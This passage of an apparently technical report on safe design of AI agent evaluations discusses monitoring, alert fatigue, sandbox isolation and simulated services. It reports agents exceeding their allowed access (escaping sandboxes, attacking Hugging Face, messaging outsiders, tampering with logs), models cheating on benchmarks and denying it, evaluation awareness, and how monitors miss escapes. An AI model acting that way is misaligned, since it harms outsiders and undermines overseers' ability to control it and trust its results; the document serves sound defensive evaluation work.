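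Analysts using layer of protection analysis usually assume that a person with a clear alarm and a defined response fails one time in ten. A 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, written for the American nuclear regulator, estimates that a control-room team has essentially no chance of diagnosing an abnormal event within one minute. The team's chance of failing to diagnose it falls to one in ten within 10 minutes, one in 100 within 20 minutes and one in 1,000 within half an hour. The handbook puts the chance of failing to respond to a given alarm at one in 10,000 if it sounds alone, one in 20 if ten sound close together, and one in four if there are more than forty. These estimates rest largely on expert judgement. They describe trained crews with written procedures, so evaluators should expect to do worse.

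Based on the estimates, OpenAI's allowance of 30 minutes seems sensible, provided that there are few alerts. If an evaluator launches 20,000 runs and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of them, staff have 200 false alarms to investigate, which takes 100 hours at half an hour each. People in that position start dismissing alerts. At Anthropic, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

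A real attack could also set off an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a monitor that paged responders separately for each one would have overwhelmed them. The monitor should group alerts that probably share a cause and rank them by how much damage the agent could be doing.

Plants use automatic trips to shut equipment down when an operator wouldn't have time to act. Restarting a plant after a false trip can take days and is itself dangerous. A false trip in an evaluation usually loses only one run, which can be repeated, so evaluators can stop first and investigate afterwards. The agent then stays stopped until staff decide to restart the run, even if they are busy, asleep or wrong about the urgency. If OpenAI's system had worked that way on 27 June, somebody would have had to argue for letting the agents continue.

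### Newer models are harder to monitor

A monitor that works on today's models may not work on the next ones. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026 AISI published a report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might weaken. By December AISI had measurements from the models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening in those models, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

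One of the tests resembles an evaluation environment. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45 percent of its attempts, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure was below 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for the newest model tested, whose developer AISI did not name.

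The 45 percent figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64 percent of the total. Across all runs, it got out unnoticed about 16 percent of the time. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the evaluator expects refusals, which evaluators usually try to prevent in cyber evaluations. Together, the weak sandbox and the monitor let 45 percent of attempts through unnoticed, far more than the 10 percent failure rate that engineers assume for a single simple safeguard.

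The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which is a good reason to combine it with a strong sandbox. The sandbox blocks the simple ways out, so an agent that escapes anyway will probably have to do something conspicuous.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning face a different problem, because models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of this ability to better basic training and predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written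 reasoning. The paper describes its measures as imperfect proxies. Solving a problem without written reasoning is also different from hiding a plan, and agents still write a great deal during long runs.

Still, the prediction raises doubts about OpenAI's repairs. The monitoring OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face incident relies heavily on written reasoning, and its claim about paging staff a day early applies to models whose reasoning was unusually frank. The monitors also examine actions, which should keep them useful for longer, but AISI's sandbox test suggests that actions are becoming harder to judge too.

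AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) nonetheless describes monitoring as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm. As with barriers, evaluators should remeasure a monitor's catch rate for each new model. They should not assume that a better monitor will be available when they need one.

### What monitoring finds that removal can't

Evaluators can remove only the routes they know about. They knew that OpenAI's package server could fetch packages from the internet, but nobody knew about the flaws that let agents use it as a general internet connection. The crash and the alert of 5 July led responders to one of those flaws, and OpenAI reported it to JFrog the next day. Nobody removed the open connection in Irregular's environments until a search of transcripts revealed it. In both cases, monitoring came too late to protect the first victims, but it gave evaluators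 the information they needed to remove the route.

Monitoring also shows whether a removal has worked. A test before the run covers only the routes somebody thought to test, but agents try many others during the run. Anthropic's live classifier partly serves this purpose, because it looks for models that have unexpectedly obtained internet access.

Failed attempts can also warn staff of a problem. OpenAI rebuilt its package server early on 6 July. OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server shortly before 13:00 that day. About 35 hours later, an attempt succeeded. An alarm on blocked requests would have given staff that time to find out who was making the attempts and why. Process-safety engineers collect near misses for the same reason, to learn about a hazard before anyone is harmed. The alarm is practical only if blocked requests are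 rare, and agents that routinely ask for missing packages would set it off all day. A complete local package library would reduce those false alarms.

Monitoring is also the main way to discover that a score is meaningless. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Asking the model is therefore a poor substitute for reading the transcript. AISI found the cheating with an automated monitor, which it refined several times to reduce false alarms and checked against examples identified by hand. Because the monitor may have missed some cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

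In one AISI test, a configuration mistake made a cyber task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The alert revealed the broken task, the attempt to cheat and an outside route that an agent would use. A scorer that checked only for the flag would have recorded an ordinary failure.

Records can also explain where the behaviour came from. OpenAI reviewed training runs for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had stayed fairly constant, while the more serious kind had risen sharply. The incident alone could not have revealed this, and the review was possible because the records had survived. Some agents had tried to tamper with their own logs, but OpenAI found no attempt that changed the copies its monitors read. An evaluator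 should keep those copies where no agent can reach them.

On 19 July, agents at OpenAI took over the container running one of the challenges. They captured its flag at 17:34, three minutes before staff began ending the runs. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had a working exploit for the intended flaw, so they may have deserved the pass. Only the record of the run can show whether they did, because the flag would have been the same either way.

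## How removing access changes what an evaluation measures

The most serious objection to removing hazards from an evaluation environment is that it can prevent an agent from passing, and reviewers can't correct that result afterward. If an agent fails because it couldn't download a tool, the transcript gives little sign of whether the model would have succeeded with the tool. Reviewers can still use the transcript to cancel a pass that the agent didn't earn.

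### The case for realism

Human hackers download tools, read documentation and look up how others have attacked similar systems, and agents do the same when they can. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, searched its past evaluation logs and found that agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. On cyber tasks they also consulted reference sheets and looked up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers that helps with some encryption challenges. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) treats all these uses as legitimate. CAISI also decided to let agents download a target program's source code, because human researchers often would.

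If a test overstates a model's ability, the developer may delay the release or add unnecessary safeguards. If a test understates it, the developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and attackers can then give the model every tool and website that the evaluator left out. AISI had this in mind when it gave its agents the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

An evaluator also can't list in advance everything that might help an agent. A closed environment contains only what its builders thought to include, so it can miss behavior that an open one would reveal. The July incident is an uncomfortable example. AISI's agents tried to manipulate real people unprompted, which AISI had never observed before and would not have seen in a range where the agents couldn't reach anyone.

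Official guidance supports realistic testing but doesn't assume that this always requires internet access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, advises outside testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to misjudge a model badly, and recommends test conditions close to real use. It also recommends disabling internet access where a test doesn't need it, because models search for benchmark answers. It covers automated tests in general and leaves many agent-specific questions to other guides. CAISI, which tests agents, thinks some tasks may strictly require full internet access, while agents can solve others without any.

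### Budgets and tools

The best measurements of how a restriction lowers a score come from limits on computing budgets. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, or units of text, that an agent can use per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes experiments in which AISI and Irregular raised their caps far above the usual level. Agents solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warned that a model with a 5 percent success rate on a small budget might reach 30 percent on a large one, which could take it across a threshold in a developer's safety framework.

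AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) expresses the effect of a larger token budget as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models on AISI's narrower cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

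*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on two of AISI's ranges, reports no plateau in scores at the budgets tested. But in *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark built on real software, agents gained a lot when their time limit rose from 30 to 60 minutes and less from another 30.

Access to tools can also affect an agent's score. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), an agent solved 73 percent of challenges with its richer set of tools and 61 percent without it. Removing hints from a retrieval system also reduced the number of challenges it solved by 14. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), better tools raised an agent's score on a set of web-hacking tasks from 54 to 68. The same tools made no difference on a practice network, where the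 agent took over two machines either way. The paper attributes this to a bottleneck in planning.

Written hacking instructions had a less certain effect. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) found a gain of 8.9 percentage points over 180 runs, but the confidence interval ranged from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. A study of that size could easily miss a moderate benefit.

These experiments show that a badly equipped test can greatly understate a model's ability. But they are weak evidence for allowing open internet access, because an evaluator can supply larger budgets and better tools inside a sealed environment. A bigger token budget requires no connection except the one to the model. Runs with AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 each on average, although the total adds up over many tasks and repeats. Longer runs also give an agent more time to find a gap in its containment,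 so an evaluator who raises the budget has more reason to close any routes out of the environment.

### What internet access adds

The effect of internet access itself is much less clear. No published cyber or autonomy experiment appears to have run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a connection while changing nothing else.

The closest evidence on the effect of removing web access comes from *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026), which compared an existing hacking agent with a version that had a web search tool and a prompt to begin each challenge with a search. *CTFusion* tested both versions with three models on 180 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions. The original agent solved 12.6 percent of the challenges, and the version with search solved 24.1 percent.

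Cheating could account for the entire rise in the success rate with web access, so an evaluator who removed access would not necessarily be hiding half of the agent's ability. The logs contained 71 attempts at cheating. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a published solution. In one case it installed a public software package that contained the answers to the whole benchmark. With three models and 180 challenges, the rise amounts to about 62 additional solves, fewer than the 71 attempts. Cheating may account for only part of the rise, since the agent might have solved some of those challenges without help.

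Lee and colleagues also followed one challenge in detail and found that the agent solved it both with and without web search, but in different ways. The version with web search first read general guides to hacking competitions. The version without it examined the program, found a function that printed the flag, and sent the program that function's address. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of what they read.

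*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) concluded in hindsight that its agents had not needed network access. The agents wrote programs to solve a type of logic problem. Early agents with internet access kept picking up information about the withheld test problems, and the researchers found this nearly impossible to prevent. They then turned off the web search tool and told the agents to stay offline, but left the network open so that agents could install packages. No agent tried to install any, though the agents may have thought that the instruction to stay offline forbade it.

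A proper test would use unpublished challenges and randomly assign runs to a sealed environment, a large stored library or a live connection, all with the same prompt and budget. If agents did no better with the live connection than with the library, realism would be a poor reason to keep the connection. Nobody can quantify how much a sealed environment understates agents' ability until someone runs this experiment.

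### When the answer is online

There is much better evidence that access lets agents find answers instead of working them out. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 challenges from the Cybench benchmark. Every agent had web tools, and only the prompt varied. One version had no rule against cheating. A mild version told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. A strict version listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program then checked every transcript, and a person reviewed disputed cases.

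| Prompt | Tasks passed | Tasks passed without cheating | Tasks on which the agent tried to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Mild rule | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Strict rule | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

Without a rule against searching, the raw pass rate was too high as a measure of the agent's ability, because more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Counting only honest passes gave too low a rate, because an agent that looks up an answer early never shows whether it could have found the answer itself. Honest passes rose by about ten points once the prompt discouraged searching.

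Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. With no rule, it passed 19 tasks, but only eight of them honestly. With the mild rule, it passed 20, all honestly. An evaluator who had only discarded the cheated passes would have credited the model with eight tasks, less than half of the 20 it could pass honestly. Under the strict rule it passed 14, which may reflect too much caution. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of four tasks or fewer.

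Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63 percent of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. When Cursor sealed the projects' version histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score would have fallen by about 55 points instead of 14 if the model had been unable to produce any of those fixes on its own, so it evidently looked up many answers that it could have worked out. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Because Cursor made both changes at once, its figures don't show how much of either fall came from the internet restriction.

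Earlier estimates of cheating were much lower. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that agents had solved a Cybench task by cheating in 0.3 percent of CAISI's logs, compared with about 15 percent of runs in Kouremetis and colleagues. The gap comes partly from newer models and partly from method. CAISI counted only confirmed cases in which cheating produced the solution, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the agent had searched for the challenge by name, even if the search hadn't supplied the answer. The true rate for those models probably lies between what the two methods would give.

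*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) grants that agents that find answers online show some capability, possibly an important one, but argues that the score then overstates the skill the test was meant to measure. Whether a search counts as cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Attackers often use published code to exploit known flaws, so a test of how quickly a model can attack unpatched systems should include such code. But companies don't publish instructions for breaking into their own networks, so if an agent downloads the flag in a test of that ability, the evaluator learns nothing about whether it could break in.

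Restricting internet access without removing it often leaves the answers available to the model. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* describes testers who blocked most of the web but left GitHub on a list of sites allowed for package downloads. The Chinese model Kimi K3 found the solutions on GitHub. Allowing only package libraries can leak answers too. CAISI caught OpenAI's o3 model installing the latest version of a program it was supposed to repair and reading the fix in its code. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline and limits its cyber tests to package installation and specific approved sites. A package library frozen at an earlier date would prevent this kind of leak in the cyber tests.

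*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed benchmarks in which agents fix security flaws and found none that enforced isolation at the network level. Most of these flaws have a published fix, so an agent that can search the web may only need to copy it.

Evaluators who keep internet access have to check for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that more capable models were no more or less prone to cheating than weaker ones. Searching for solutions was a common method, and The Decoder notes that GPT-5.6 Sol did it the most. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result, which delays publication.

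An agent without web access can still cheat by searching its own sandbox for the flag. In the experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, the strict prompt cut cases of web cheating from 161 to 25, but cases of searching the sandbox rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never searched the sandbox started doing so. The increase is small, and a prompt isn't the same as a closed connection, but an evaluator who removes web access should expect more probing of whatever remains and keep the flag off the agent's machine.

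### Realism for ability and for inclination

A sealed environment can also look artificial. Familiar websites don't load, and every company is fictional. An agent may conclude that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behaviour. It might act more carefully than usual or, thinking nobody can get hurt, do things it would otherwise avoid.

The strict prompt, unlike the mild one, told agents that somebody was monitoring the evaluation. Under the strict prompt, attempts at cheating fell by more than half, while the rate of honest passes hardly changed. The strict prompt also listed the forbidden actions and the penalty, so the drop can't all be attributed to the mention of monitoring. Still, the result suggests that reminding a model it is in a test can change what it is willing to do much more than what it is able to do.

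A real connection doesn't solve the problem, because models can make the opposite mistake and treat the real internet as a simulation, as Anthropic's did. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that their actions were real. Belief may not determine what a model does anyway, since Claude Mythos 5 went ahead about as often in Anthropic's replays when it had stronger evidence that its target was real.

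Evaluators can't reliably detect this awareness by reading transcripts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and calls measuring unstated awareness an open research problem. AISI had a similar problem detecting cheating, because models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Counting the runs in which a model says it is being tested therefore gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test.

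Removing access affects a test of ability much less than a test of inclination. A test of ability might measure, for example, whether a model can break into a well-defended network. It needs realistic targets, but it usually doesn't matter if the agent knows they are targets. Capture-the-flag tasks usually lack varied machines and defensive monitoring. Ghanem wanted both, along with false leads and a coherent story in which a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network is built. An evaluator can provide all of this without an outside connection.

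A test of inclination asks whether a model would attack an outsider if it had the chance. The attack can be technically easy, but the outsider has to seem real. The model also has to feel free to misbehave, so a prompt full of warnings would spoil the measurement. This is a reason to test inclination and ability separately. In an ability test, the evaluator can state the rules and mention the monitoring, as long as this doesn't lower the solve rate. In an inclination test, the evaluator can leave these out and give the model access to a fake but convincing outsider.

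The separation no longer holds if a model deliberately performs worse when it recognises a test, for example to avoid triggering restrictions. An ability test would then also have to look real. A live internet connection would be an unreliable way to achieve this, because models have mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Rewarding the model for success, or training it briefly on similar tasks, would probably do more to reveal a hidden ability.

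The July incident can be read as support for live testing, since it exposed a willingness to deceive that AISI had not expected. But it was a poor way to measure that willingness. The people the agents wrote to had not agreed to take part, and AISI could not repeat the encounter or change one detail at a time. Once the live connection had helped reveal the behavior, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI could study it in simulation.

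### Tools and pages supplied in advance

The simplest substitute for a live connection is to install the tools beforehand or offer them through a read-only package library. This covers most of what CAISI saw agents use the internet for, but it doesn't let them find an obscure tool that nobody on the evaluation team knew about. A strong model can sometimes write the missing tool itself, but this uses tokens, so the evaluator should raise the token budget. If scores are still rising at the budget limit, a missing tool may be part of the reason.

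An evaluator can give the agent stored web pages instead of documentation and reference sheets. If the collection is large and searchable, the agent still has to decide what to look for and which pages to trust. The evaluator can also remove published solutions from the collection. But it goes out of date, and it lacks pages that nobody thought to save. For example, a test of whether a model can exploit a flaw announced yesterday needs a fresh copy.

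Some websites respond to input. FactorDB, for example, accepts a number and returns its factors, so a saved page helps only if someone has already looked up that number. Saving only the results for the numbers in the challenge would tell the agent which ones to attack. Instead, the evaluator could provide a program that factorises numbers, which tests nearly the same skill but may need more computing power than a lookup.

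### Simulated websites and people

When an agent needs to submit forms, open accounts or post messages, the evaluator can build working imitations of the services involved. A local code-sharing site can accept uploads and run automatic checks on them, and a local package library can let a fictional company install whatever the agent publishes. These imitations run real software, so a flawed attack fails as it would outside the test environment.

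Simulated environments are much less faithful in how outsiders react. A real site has spam filters, moderators and other users, and its defences change without notice, whereas an imitation has only what the evaluator built. The maintainer in the July incident refused the malicious code, but with a simulated project that accepted every contribution, the evaluation would have recorded a successful attack.

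Another model can play the people the agent interacts with, such as an employee of the target company who answers email or a volunteer who reviews a code change. The evaluator then has to choose how gullible this model should be, and the agent's success rate depends heavily on that choice. The model may be too trusting, or it may recognise a manipulative message that a tired person would have missed. An evaluator who wants to know how well the agent deceives people can compare the simulated people with consenting human volunteers on a sample of messages. This comparison is unnecessary if the evaluator only wants to know whether the agent attempts deception, because an attempt counts regardless of the reply.

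### Responses written by another model

Evaluators can go further and build no environment. The agent issues commands as usual, but another model reads them and writes the output a computer might have returned. Anthropic used this method for scenarios based on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. Nothing the agent does can reach an outside system, because no command runs.

Simulating access instead of granting it lets evaluators stage situations that would be expensive or reckless to build, such as an attack on a large company's servers. They can also quickly change one detail and run the scenario again, which is a large advantage over a live test when measuring what a model is inclined to do.

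Using a language model to simulate the environment is a bad way to measure hacking ability. Whether an attack on a program works can depend on a single byte, which the simulator can't reliably predict. It may report that an attack worked when it would have crashed, or that an unusual attack failed when it would have worked. Over a long run, its output may also become inconsistent, for instance by leaving out a file that the agent created hours earlier. Such inconsistencies can reveal the simulation to the agent, which also weakens the evidence about what the agent is inclined to do.

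A mixed design avoids some of these problems. The targets can be real virtual machines, so attacks on them actually succeed or fail, while a model writes the replies from everything outside the range. If the agent tries to contact a stranger's website, it gets a plausible page instead of an error, and the evaluator learns what the agent would have done next. The model that writes the pages should have no tools or outside access, because the agent's messages go straight into its prompt and could manipulate it.

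### Buying computing power and passing identity checks

Autonomy tests depend on simulation more than cyber tests do. A model operating on its own would have to deal with companies that take payment and check customers' identities, and an evaluator shouldn't let an agent deceive a real company. AISI's RepliBench simulates those services and checks.

A simulated purchase of computing power can be quite faithful, even though no company receives an order and no money changes hands. In one possible design, the environment contains an imitation of a cloud company's sign-up page that accepts the same commands as the real service. The agent enters an email address, and a confirmation code arrives in a mailbox inside the environment. A mock payment service deducts the price from a balance set by the evaluator. The agent then receives login details for a real virtual machine elsewhere in the sealed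 environment. It still has to copy files there, install software and keep the machine running, so those parts of the task test real skills.

Identity checks are harder to imitate. The evaluator can ask for a code from a text message or a photograph of an identity document, and have a script decide whether to accept it. But real companies also look at the customer's payment history, network address and behaviour after sign-up, and they keep the details secret. These checks can matter a great deal, as they did for the agents that tried to open accounts on PyPI and GitHub. An evaluation whose simulated form accepts any plausible entry would overstate what the agent could do.

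An evaluator can use that bias deliberately. If the simulated check is easier than the real one in every respect, an agent that repeatedly fails it would probably fail the real one too, unless the failures come from a refusal or a fault in the simulation. The test can therefore provide some reassurance about a weak model, but a pass doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the real check might still stop it. This bias suits release decisions, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger.

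Passing separate tasks also doesn't show that a model could carry out the whole sequence. A model that completed each of RepliBench's four stages 80 percent of the time would complete all four about 41 percent of the time if the results were independent. It could do better by retrying failed steps, or worse if an early mistake exposed it later. Keeping computing power for months is especially hard to simulate, because a test of a few hours has to compress months of bills, security updates and fraud reviews.

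The people who build the simulation can keep it reasonably close to the real service by signing up for that service themselves, with their own names and money, and adding every check they meet to the simulation. They will see only the checks that an honest customer sees, so the simulation will still lack the ones that a company reserves for suspicious accounts.

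## Choosing a design for a particular evaluation

An evaluator should decide what a test is for before deciding what the agent can reach. For example, how the evaluator will use the result determines whether it matters that a simulated cloud company lacks the real one's fraud checks.

### A procedure in eight steps

Monitoring comes late in this procedure, because an evaluator who begins by choosing a monitor has already accepted the hazard.

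1. State the decision that the test informs. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* starts there, then works out the threat, the abilities it would require and the thresholds for concern. The evaluator should also write down which results would change the decision.
2. List each affordance and the harm it permits. The list should include information as well as connections. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only way out was through internal proxies to language models. The agent identified AISI from domain names in network settings and certificates, and also worked out its operator's full name. Details like these would help an agent write a convincing message to staff.
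3. Ask whether the measurement needs it. Whoever wants the affordance should name a step of the task that would fail without it and explain how that failure could change the decision. Somebody who isn't responsible for the schedule should judge the answer.
4. Remove the affordance if possible. Otherwise substitute something safer, and if no substitute will do, narrow it.
5. Verify the result. Staff should check that the closed routes are closed and that the task still has a solution, because sealing a network can break a task.
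6. Add independent layers for whatever remains. OpenAI, for example, is adding decoys that work as tripwires. An evaluator could leave a fake password on the machine that hosts the sandbox, where no agent should ever see it. Any attempt to use it would reveal an escape.
7. Set stop conditions before the first run. These should say which events end one run, which end all of them, and who may restart them. According to Irregular, the out-of-scope actions in its tests usually came hundreds of turns into a run, so staff shouldn't relax after a quiet start.
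8. Review the design when a more capable model arrives. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so a newer model is not necessarily a more restrained one. Names need checking more often than that, because people register new domains all the time and a fictional company can acquire a real namesake.

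The written answers also give the evaluator and the developer a shared record of the set-up. For this reason, Irregular plans to document each challenge's assumptions with its customers.

### Two evaluations side by side

Two invented evaluations show how the procedure works. In the first, a developer wants to know whether a new model needs stronger safeguards against hacking. The agent starts with a machine full of hacking tools and must take over a simulated company's network in many steps. In the second, the developer wants to know whether the model could obtain computing power without human help. The agent must open an account with a cloud company, pay for a machine, copy a model onto it and keep it running.

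The table gives the result of steps two to four for each.

| What the agent might use | Cyber range | Autonomy test |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Read-only package snapshot | Read-only package snapshot |
| Reference material | Saved documentation | Saved copies of a cloud company's help pages |
| Companies and people | Fictional company with a reserved domain name | Imitation sign-up page, mailbox and payment service |
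| Passwords and money | New passwords for each run that work nowhere else | Mock balance |
| Computers | Virtual machines inside the range | Virtual machine inside the sealed environment, which the agent "rents" |
| Model weights | None | Small public model in place of the one under test |
| Contact with other runs | None | None |

Most of these substitutes barely affect the measurement. For example, a harmless public model can replace the dangerous model's weights and test just as well whether the agent can move a large file and get a model working on another machine. If something goes wrong, the model that ends up on a stranger's computer is harmless.

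The rented computer is easier to overlook. A real cloud machine normally has its own internet connection, so an agent that succeeds in renting one gains unrestricted internet access even if the sandbox can contact only the cloud company. The evaluator therefore has to run the connection tests from the rented computer as well as from the agent's starting point.

The stop conditions differ too. In the range, any traffic to an outside address should end all the runs, while a target that stops responding should end only its own run. In the autonomy test, the evaluator also needs a rule for machines and background programs that are still running after the run ends, since an agent trying to sustain itself has a reason to leave some behind.

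### Comparing three designs

An evaluator could run either test with live access and a monitor, with restricted access, or in full isolation with substitutes. For the range, restricted access means downloads from a few approved sites. For the autonomy test, it means a single cloud company that has agreed to take part. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- Each test has 200 runs of 30 hours, with 100 running at a time, so the whole set takes 60 hours.
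- With live access, an agent tries to act out of scope in 8 percent of runs, as in AISI's July evaluation.
- A monitor stops nine in ten of these attempts in time, and its misses are independent.
- In the range with restricted access, one attempt in four could succeed through an approved site.
- An isolated environment has a 1 percent chance of an open route that nobody noticed.
- With live access, half of the autonomy runs succeed in opening an account.
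- Two people watch every monitored run around the clock, which takes 15 person-days.
- Substitutes for the range take 40 person-days to build and 5 to prepare for each evaluation. Those for the autonomy test take 80 and 10.

Only the 8 percent comes from a real evaluation, and most of those cases involved one model. The other numbers are guesses that an evaluator should replace.

| Test and design | Harm to outsiders | Measurement error | Staff cost | Speed |
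|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, live access with monitoring | 80% chance that at least one attempt gets through | Results can shift as the web changes | 15 person-days each time | Quick to set up; an incident can halt everything |
| Range, approved downloads with monitoring | 33% chance | Small if the list is good | 15 person-days each time, plus upkeep of the list | The list needs testing |
| Range, isolation | At most a 1% chance | May understate ability | 40 person-days once, then 5 each time | Slow to build, then quick |
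| Autonomy, live access with monitoring | About 100 false accounts | Real checks, but companies may start blocking the tests | 15 person-days each time, plus bills | Quick until a company objects |
| Autonomy, one consenting company | Small if the rented machines are sealed | Reflects one company's checks | 15 person-days each time, plus negotiation | Possibly weeks to agree terms |
| Autonomy, isolation | At most a 1% chance | May overstate success at sign-up | 80 person-days once, then 10 each time | Slow to build, then quick |

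For the range, isolation is the best choice unless the evaluator plans to use the environment only a few times and accepts the risk to outsiders. On these figures, isolation costs the same as monitored live access after four evaluations and less from the fifth onward. It also makes results easier to reproduce, because saved pages don't change between tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, as well as internal and external validity.

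Isolation may still hide some of the model's ability. An evaluator can estimate how much by recording every request for something the environment lacks. Suppose the model completes the attack in 60 of the 200 runs and fails in another 12 after asking for a missing tool. Even if all 12 would have succeeded with the tool, the success rate would rise only from 30 to 36 percent. That increase would not affect the decision if the developer's threshold is 50 percent, but it could if the threshold is 33 percent. In that case, the evaluator should add the missing tools and repeat those 12 runs, still without a connection.

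This calculation assumes that missing access did not contribute to the other failures. An agent may drop a plan without requesting anything, so somebody should also read a sample of the transcripts from those failures.

A simulated network can be hard enough for evaluators to learn something new about the strongest models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, a hardened company network in which AISI had not planted a path for an attacker. Such a range may have no known solution, so evaluators should run it only in isolation.

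Live access causes a different problem in the autonomy test. An agent in the range harms outsiders when it strays from its task, which a monitor can try to recognise. In the autonomy test, opening a cloud account under a false identity is part of the task, so a monitor that prevented it would also prevent the test. Companies would have good reason to object, as GitHub did when it confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions in July had violated its terms of service. They might also block the evaluator's addresses after a few dozen suspicious applications, causing later runs to fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

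Isolation would take 16 autonomy evaluations to break even with live access on staff costs, so the main reason to choose it here is to prevent harm. The evaluator can begin with the imitation and stop there if few runs get through sign-up. If most do, the decision may depend on whether a real company would have turned the agent away. The evaluator could then ask staff at a company that has agreed to help which of the agent's completed applications they would have refused, without the agent ever being in contact with the company.

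This still leaves out checks on what customers do after signing up. To test those, the evaluator would need the consenting company to host some runs, with a spending cap, rented machines that have no outside connection, and accounts that close when the run ends.

### What published guidance asks for

Developers and governments have published several sets of rules or advice on these choices.

| Guidance | Who decides on internet access | Default | How evaluators check isolation |
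|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's practices for partners, August 2026 | Anthropic and the evaluator, case by case | None, except the connection to the model | Verify the configuration before every evaluation; have the model attack the sandbox |
| AISI's sandboxing guidance, August 2025 | Senior responsible owners and technical leads, case by case | Depends on the evaluation's risks | Follow a set-up guide for the chosen sandbox |
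| AISI's revised policy, 2026 | Whoever grants access must actively justify it | None without a justification | Finer network controls, plus real-time monitoring |
| OpenAI's plans, 2026 | Case by case for lower-risk research; no live access for high-risk runs | High-risk runs get at most a cached service | Its own models regularly test the controls |
| International network's document, July 2026 | The evaluator | Disable access where it isn't essential | Consult other guides |

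Anthropic judges requests for access by whether it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope, while AISI asks for a reason for the access. Under Anthropic's rule, an evaluator with a good enough monitor could keep a connection that the test doesn't need. AISI now also uses real-time monitoring, and combining the two is better. Reviewers should assess need first, because they can refuse unneeded access without having to assess the monitor.

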